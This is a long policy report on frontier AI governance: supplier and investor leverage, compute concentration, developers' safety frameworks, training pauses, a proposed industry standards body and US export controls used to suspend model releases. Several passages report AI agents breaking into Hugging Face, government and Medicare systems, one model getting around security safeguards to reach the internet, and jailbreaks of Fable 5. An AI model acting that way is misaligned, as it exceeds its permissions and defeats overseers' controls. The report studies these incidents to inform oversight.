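Anthropic gets cheaper financing in return. The largest part of the debt that Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest, while the debt it does not back pays 8.5%. Broadcom's backing explains only part of the gap, because the 5.75% debt is also repaid earlier.

Google plays a similar role for five data centers that the company Fluidstack will rent on Anthropic's behalf. At one of them, if Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease. A serious default could therefore give two of Anthropic's suppliers, one of them also a direct competitor, control of the machines and buildings Anthropic runs on. The suppliers can use these remedies only after a missed payment or another breach, and Anthropic has had ample cash to avoid one.

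### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft used to have more control over OpenAI than any supplier has over Anthropic. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it first invested in 2019. In January 2025 it exchanged that exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which let it match any competitor's offer to supply new capacity. It gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and pledged to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

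Under the current terms, which date from April 2026, Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to, but OpenAI may sell them through any cloud. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap.

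An older clause tied some of Microsoft's rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI matches people across most work. Microsoft had exclusive access until the companies agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) points out that the new terms remove this clause. Payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so OpenAI can no longer end them by declaring that it has reached AGI.

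The license matters most for decisions about withdrawing models, because a company that holds a license to a model may be able to keep offering it after the developer stops. The announcement leaves open whether Microsoft could keep offering a model that OpenAI withdrew for safety reasons, or use one that OpenAI decided not to release.

A break with OpenAI would also hurt Microsoft. OpenAI brought in $10 billion of revenue for the company in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

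### Nvidia and the state investors

Nvidia, too, invests in companies that buy its chips. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia chips. Two months earlier Nvidia had signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI deployed Nvidia systems. The companies never signed a contract of that size, and in February 2026 Nvidia invested $30 billion in an OpenAI funding round.

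Critics call such deals circular. In the simplest case, a supplier buys $10 billion of stock, the developer spends that money on the supplier's chips, and the supplier records a sale that its own money paid for. If demand for AI then disappoints, the supplier loses both the customer and the value of the stock. The published figures for Anthropic don't match this case very well. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least six times as much with Amazon. Most of the difference has to come from customers and other investors.

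Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, are a smaller presence. Anthropic named Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX among the investors in its May 2026 funding round, along with the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. MGX was also among the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. None of these funds has a publicly known right to influence a model.

Investors' influence would more plausibly come from a company's hope of future money. In a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei worried that the implicit promise of later investment could give Gulf states some soft power over Anthropic. He proposed taking the money but refusing any conditions the investors asked for.

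### How concentrated each layer is

A supplier's refusal matters less when there are many others to turn to. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every firm's squared percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one seller scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. Under their 2023 guidelines, US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated.

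The best data is on who owns AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds as much computing power as about 5 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. It puts this at roughly 25% of the world's total, which would therefore be about 20 million. longform.social reports Epoch AI's estimates for the next four companies.

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
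| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 25 |
| These five | 14.25 | 71.25% | 1,239 |

If nobody else owns more than Oracle, the remaining 29% can add at most about 140 points to the index. The total is therefore between roughly 1,240 and 1,380, which indicates a moderately concentrated market. But Epoch AI found that the five firms' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

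Ownership is far more concentrated by country. All five owners are American, and squaring their combined 71% share gives more than 5,000, even before counting other US owners. American firms also build abroad, so ownership doesn't show where the chips are. An older Epoch AI dataset, which covers only a fraction of the world's chips, placed about 75% of the computing power of large AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025.

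Chip design is more concentrated than chip ownership. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so Nvidia's share alone adds more than 2,500 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. Google's TPUs are the main alternative. Google itself holds TPUs equivalent to nearly 4 million H100s, or about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

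Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated layer. Precise market shares for AI chips are hard to find, but TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones. A company with 90% of a market would add 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration with a maximum of 10,000. TSMC's most advanced factories are in Taiwan. Chinese designers such as Huawei rely largely on Chinese manufacturers because US export controls restrict their access to TSMC.

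Signed contracts give a rough guide for cloud services. In AIStockWire's tally, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon together account for about 54% of the $1.57 trillion. The percentage is approximate because the tally includes much less for Anthropic than the $900 billion in its prospectus.

The index also leaves out ties between layers. Google, for example, designs chips, owns more compute than anyone else, runs a cloud business, sells its own models and holds 13.4% of Anthropic. Owning chips is also different from using them to build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute, around 8% of the total, and concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Enough chips exist to meet the needs of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the chips' owners have other uses for them.

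### Influence on the record

Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers may not have used the rights they hold, and there is no public evidence that Amazon, Google or Broadcom has used a contract to change what Anthropic trains or releases.

By contrast, investors have had some leverage over OpenAI. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to arrange up to $40 billion for the company, but could cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured its business by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October. It had other reasons to do so, but up to $20 billion depended on this change in governance. In July 2025 OpenAI's plan to buy the coding company Windsurf collapsed, reportedly in part because Microsoft's license would have covered Windsurf's technology. These cases concern corporate structure and business deals, and neither shows an investor deciding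 whether a model was safe to release.

The lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring, because much of the record is not public. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. Of the eighteen relationships it found, only four appear by name in both sides' filings. Anthropic's commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai appears in Akamai's filings but not in the prospectus. If an investor or supplier applied pressure by phone, that would leave even less of a record than these deals.

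Competition authorities can demand private documents, and several have examined these partnerships. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had obtained various rights to consultation, some control and exclusive terms, and that developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, deprive competitors of chips and talent, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

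Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined only whether each partnership amounted to a merger it could investigate. It decided in 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell below the size thresholds. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to acquire control, so there was no new merger to review. The European Commission had also concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

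None of these inquiries ended with an order to undo a partnership. Under merger law, regulators look for control, and a supplier can have considerable leverage without it. Anthropic tells investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee or manage. Lina Khan, who opened the American inquiry as the commission's chair, said in the week of the listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

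### After the fall in AI shares

Investors grew warier of AI in autumn 2026, and the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. When share prices fall, anyone who still has money to invest generally gains bargaining power, because a developer must sell more shares to raise the same sum.

Anthropic has largely avoided this so far. Two days before its listing, it expected to sell shares at $70 to $78, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It sold them at $83. The $117 billion it kept from the sale, added to the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments it held in September, comes to about $249 billion, not counting what it has earned or spent since. Its commitments due in the twelve months after September total about $70.7 billion. With that much money, Anthropic can refuse an investor's conditions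 more easily than it could a year ago.

Lenders had not withdrawn either. On October 26 banks and the asset manager Blackstone announced $63 billion for another purchase of chips to lease to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). But Broadcom again had to promise to support the value of the chips. If Broadcom's shares fell far enough, that promise would reassure lenders less, and they would probably ask Anthropic for higher interest or more collateral. They could hardly ask for control of the company, because new shares do not reduce the founders' 50.1%.

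OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic because it has not yet sold shares to the public and, by AIStockWire's count, has signed even larger contracts. If private investors hesitate, those who remain can ask for more, as SoftBank did. A long slump would eventually weaken Anthropic's position too, since most of its $900 billion in commitments falls due after the coming year and the minimum payments will not fall with its share price.

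## How companies decide to train, release or hold back a model

Suppliers and investors can make it expensive to hold a model back, but the developer still makes the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are safety frameworks written to guide that decision.

### From test to decision

All three companies started from the idea that a developer should name a dangerous ability in advance, test its models for it, and strengthen its safeguards when a model comes close to having it.

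OpenAI's April 2025 version covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic training to make a known weapon, and Critical if it could help an expert to create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it deploys a model that reaches High. It must also have them in place during development if a model reaches Critical.

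At OpenAI, employees write up the test results and planned safeguards for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's senior staff. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can reverse that decision. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can also halt a release.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one so that tests give some warning before a model reaches the critical level. Once a model reaches that level, its developers have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve it before the company releases the model.

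Anthropic used to promise more than either competitor. Its 2023 policy committed it to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold until the right safeguards were ready. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. PC Gamer reported that the company now says it will put safeguards in place and publish safety evaluations and updates on how it is handling the risks. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe."

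| | Anthropic (since February 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | The calendar: a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a much more capable model | A planned release of a frontier model, or a large jump in the abilities of an agent, even one used only internally | Regular tests of the most capable models, with a fuller review at an alert threshold |
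| Who signs off | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule them | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust only through the directors it elects | The board and the foundation's safety committee | Senior management and Alphabet's board |
| Whether outsiders check | Outside reviewers in certain cases; evaluators working inside the company since autumn 2026 | Outside testers, when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | Outside testers, when Google DeepMind chooses |
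| How the rule changes | The board approves changes after consulting the trust | Executives approve changes on the advisory group's recommendation | The company revises it after periodic reviews |

Each company has rewritten its framework at least once and can do so again without outside permission. California law, however, requires companies to publish important changes and justify them.

The frameworks also allow somewhat for competition. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change and judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind has described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would achieve little if only one company adopted them. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. The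 companies therefore have the most room to lower their standards when a competitor is careless, although the public would most want caution then.

### The frameworks in real decisions

The frameworks have changed how companies release models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and launched it with added protections, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. The clearest case of a developer holding a model back is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave a restricted release two months after loosening its policy.

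The frameworks have done less to control what happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were not yet in a product, and OpenAI's framework requires less at that stage unless a model reaches the Critical threshold.

The New York Times reported in September that some of OpenAI's employees had warned managers, months before the break-in, that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during testing. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to the summary by Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. The employees identified Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the person responsible for day-to-day security decisions. Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'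 safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing.

The emails are good evidence that executives were in a hurry, but weaker evidence that a slower test would have prevented the break-in. A court may have to consider that second question, because OpenAI faces lawsuits over the break-in, including one that a legal advocacy group filed under California's anti-hacking law. The emails also point to a weakness that a better list of thresholds would not fix. If the same executives set the launch date and decide how much testing is enough, they have to weigh staff warnings against their own schedule.

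Anthropic and OpenAI have both since stopped some work on new models. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). According to Lotz (*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026), OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model."

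By the companies' accounts, the two training pauses followed incidents rather than a test score that crossed a threshold. Anthropic disclosed its pause about six months after dropping its promise to pause, so the weaker policy evidently didn't prevent one. But nobody outside the company could have required it to pause or decided how long the pause lasted.

### Amodei's call to slow down

The idea of slowing AI development had been under discussion since at least June. That month, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" should determine the rules. A day later, Anthropic wrote that the world would be better off if it could slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Inquirer, 2026).

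On September 12, Dario Amodei published a three-step plan in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, all supported a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the alarming predictions irresponsible.

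Anthropic could take only the first of these steps by itself. It did so, and embedded evaluators have since begun work there, as Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30.

In the sequel he also announced new limits on Anthropic's own work. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

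Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to align the next model better and to protect its weights from theft. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

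### What six weeks is worth

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

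The two claims are compatible because one is about Anthropic's lead and the other is about when somebody first builds a dangerous model. Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead over a competitor in six weeks. But its other research continues in the meantime, and its competitors can carry on as before, so the date of the first dangerous model hardly changes. Postponing that date was also not the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the time to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worth more than the 2 to 3 days of postponement alone.

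The 14-day wait could matter more than the training delay, though it looks shorter, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland and his colleagues predict that if the wait stayed in force throughout the rapid progress they expect, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

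The waiting period is one of five elements that Amodei proposes for legislation. Developers would also have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, under the final element, the government could stop a developer from training or deploying a model that had passed a set level of capability if safety and security had not improved to match. This closely resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would apply to all frontier developers.

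On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down alone would put them at a competitive disadvantage, as Lotz notes. This is the main reason for executives to ask for rules that also apply to their competitors.

Lifland supports most of Amodei's list but thinks it falls well short. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and that any American slowdown without a deal would therefore be too short.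 Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he relies much less on an international agreement.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic should be at the frontier at all. Amodei defends its position by describing a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to win staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but points out that Anthropic also draws competitors into a race toward superintelligence. He considers even the "top" of Anthropic's race "woefully inadequate". In November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not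 a safe AI lab.

### A standards body without a government behind it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning to regulate themselves together. The idea came from Hassabis, who in July called for the United States to create an organization to test the most powerful systems before release. The three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15.

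Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive, and the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is not clear what the body could do to a member that broke its rules, or on what terms other developers could join.

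The companies followed the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American brokers and can fine or expel those that break them. Federal law backs FINRA by generally requiring brokers to belong to it, so a broker that it expels loses most of its business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

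The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the Standards Authority as a body that the companies would create on their own, without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Unless a law or a large customer made membership necessary, a developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave and keep selling its models. The plan also fits poorly with OpenAI's position in June that private companies acting alone should not determine the rules, though OpenAI could fairly reply that it had asked for a government role and not received one.

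### The White House commitment

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six were Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

It asks each company to take four steps:

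1. Set up internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment.
2. Give a team enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering systems they should not.
3. Hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. Have a committee of the company's own board review the reports of the internal and external auditors.

In the last step, an auditor who found that a developer's monitoring had failed would report to that company's directors. The accord does not require anyone to tell a public authority. Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation would at least have chosen some of those directors, but at Meta, Zuckerberg could replace them.

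The signers announced no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. According to Görgen, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what they would be. The text allows for Congress to turn the steps into law later, and Zuckerberg described them as a start.

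Trump also said he would name someone within days to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the industry. Görgen wrote two days later that the committee had no defined membership, timeline or powers. The clearest progress on outside review since then is the arrival of embedded evaluators at Anthropic, but the company had promised this before the accord. Rugaber and colleagues noted at the time of the accord that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had already committed to them. This makes it hard to credit the accord with much, even where a company complies.

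In December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia endorsed another set of voluntary promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which call for a "human-centred approach" to AI. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited participants to a meeting in Scotland.

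### Who knows enough to write the rules

The best argument for self-regulation is that developers know things that nobody else does, because they have the weights, the training records and the engineers who built the system. Testing at scale also takes a great deal of compute. Hassabis argued that a standards body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract world-class technical talent and pay for that compute. Trump made a similar point when he said it was very hard for an outsider to examine such complex models. Rules written by engineers can also change faster than a statute, which is useful when a new model may make last year's test obsolete.

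Recent incidents weaken the claim that only developers have the necessary expertise. OpenAI's agents gained access to websites of the US Department of Commerce and the SEC in mid-2026, and the company did not notice. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions, according to Görgen.

The companies' record on reporting is a further problem, since the Standards Authority would decide how developers report incidents. A developer may have reasons to say little about an incident even when it understands it better than anyone. Görgen recounts that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox. Days later, it published a list of incidents alongside its own reporting protocol and left this one out. The company has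 since apologized.

Competitors worry instead that safety rules will favor the companies that write them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. Suppose the Standards Authority required tests costing $20 million for every model. By Epoch AI's figures, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, so testing one model would add about 0.2% to that quarter's spending. A small developer might have to give up on its model, so the rule could protect the companies that wrote it even if it made sense on safety grounds.

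Incumbents could also benefit from weak rules. If three companies certified auditors and then hired them, they would be choosing their own examiners, and an auditor with few potential customers has a reason not to upset them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) pointed out that the developers' calls for external checks leave open who would regulate dangerous models. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation instead, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

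The argument from expertise convincingly supports having industry pay for the testing and supply some of the testers, but it gives much less support to letting the same companies set the pass mark, pick the auditors and keep the results. FINRA partly separates these roles, since brokers fund it and help run it but a public agency can reject its rules. Hassabis's July proposal, in which the United States would create the body and industry would mostly fund it, was closer to that arrangement than the plan the three companies are now pursuing.

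## How the US executive branch gained a say over releases

No federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026 the Trump administration used an export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, and it persuaded OpenAI to hold back its newest model with only a request.

### The order of June 2

The administration started with a voluntary scheme. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April had alarmed officials because the model was so good at hacking. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to an essay in Just Security, an online law journal. Trump planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but pulled it hours before the ceremony because he was concerned it would slow American companies competing with China. The draft reportedly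 asked developers to share models with the government up to 90 days before release, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

The version he signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut that to 30 days. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer.

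Under Section 3(c) of the order, none of this authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* therefore describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. But this disclaimer applies only to that section. The order leaves intact agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

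### Eighteen days of export controls

The shutdown may have started with a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The host of the podcast ChinaTalk said that Jassy called someone in the administration on Thursday, June 11, to report jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards of Fable 5. The host also called the reasons for the shutdown "still sort of unclear". If his account is right, Amazon, which has no general vote at Anthropic, affected a release without using any contractual right.

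Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit seeking government records about these decisions.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains. Commerce uses this kind of notice to tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular export, whereas most export rules apply to everyone who sells a listed product. The letter's likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to an analysis in Just Security. Protect Democracy says the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

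Anthropic could no longer let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The letter therefore applied to a customer in Toronto, a French engineer visiting San Francisco, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed online.

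In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had verbally described only one narrow jailbreak, in which a user asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

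The legal uncertainty is about what counts as an export. When someone abroad sends Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay in a data center and only text crosses the border. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer named Loveless makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. The June letter covered both replies that explain how to break into a particular system, which might well be controlled technology, and replies that correct someone's grammar, which are harder to classify that way.

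Access returned in stages. On June 27 Anthropic announced that it could again offer Mythos 5 to a limited set of users, according to MeriTalk. The government had approved these users as "trusted partners" but did not name them. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

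Fable 5 came back on July 1 with extra guardrails, and it now passed some cybersecurity questions to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The change may have closed a serious gap, or it may mainly have given both sides a way to end the standoff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

### A request to OpenAI

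OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 in late June. On June 26, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI complied but did not think government vetting of early users should become standard practice. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

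| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | An export license requirement | A request |
| When it stepped in | Three days after the launch | Before the launch |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first; approved partners could use Mythos 5 from late June | A small group of partners known to the government |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | About 12 days |
| How the company responded | Complied and disputed the evidence | Complied and said the process should not become permanent |

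The GPT-5.6 episode shows that Anthropic was not the government's only target, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took it as an answer to whether the government was singling Anthropic out. But OpenAI could discuss its launch with officials in advance, while Anthropic had ninety minutes to withdraw a product that people were already using. The difference arose partly because the government acted after Anthropic had launched its models.

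### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework, but the White House did not publish it. Protect Democracy quotes an unnamed official as saying that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The participating companies can read it, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

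Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. By mid-September the government had released 132 pages, which revealed very little according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The group then narrowed its request to the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the government's legal authority, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate fixes for software flaws.

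On October 30 the government refused to release anything more. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), it withheld 60 pages in full:

- a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of an executive order dated May 24, which the government cites as its record on legal authority;
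- 28 messages to AI labs, sent between June 25 and September 17, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

The Trump administration refused to release information on an AI testing framework despite an agreement with a nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and reveal confidential customer lists. The concern about customer lists makes sense for the messages, since officials drew the partners' names from lists that developers had submitted. The national security argument is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the Act's national security exemption protects only classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may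 have been wrong.

The list of withheld records shows that the messages began the day before OpenAI's limited launch and continued for more than six weeks after the agencies finished the framework. The government was therefore still clearing early users in September, well after the two June disputes.

### Is it a licensing system?

Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. He is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and makes the argument at greater length in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued in June that the supposedly voluntary program was an involuntary system of preapproval.

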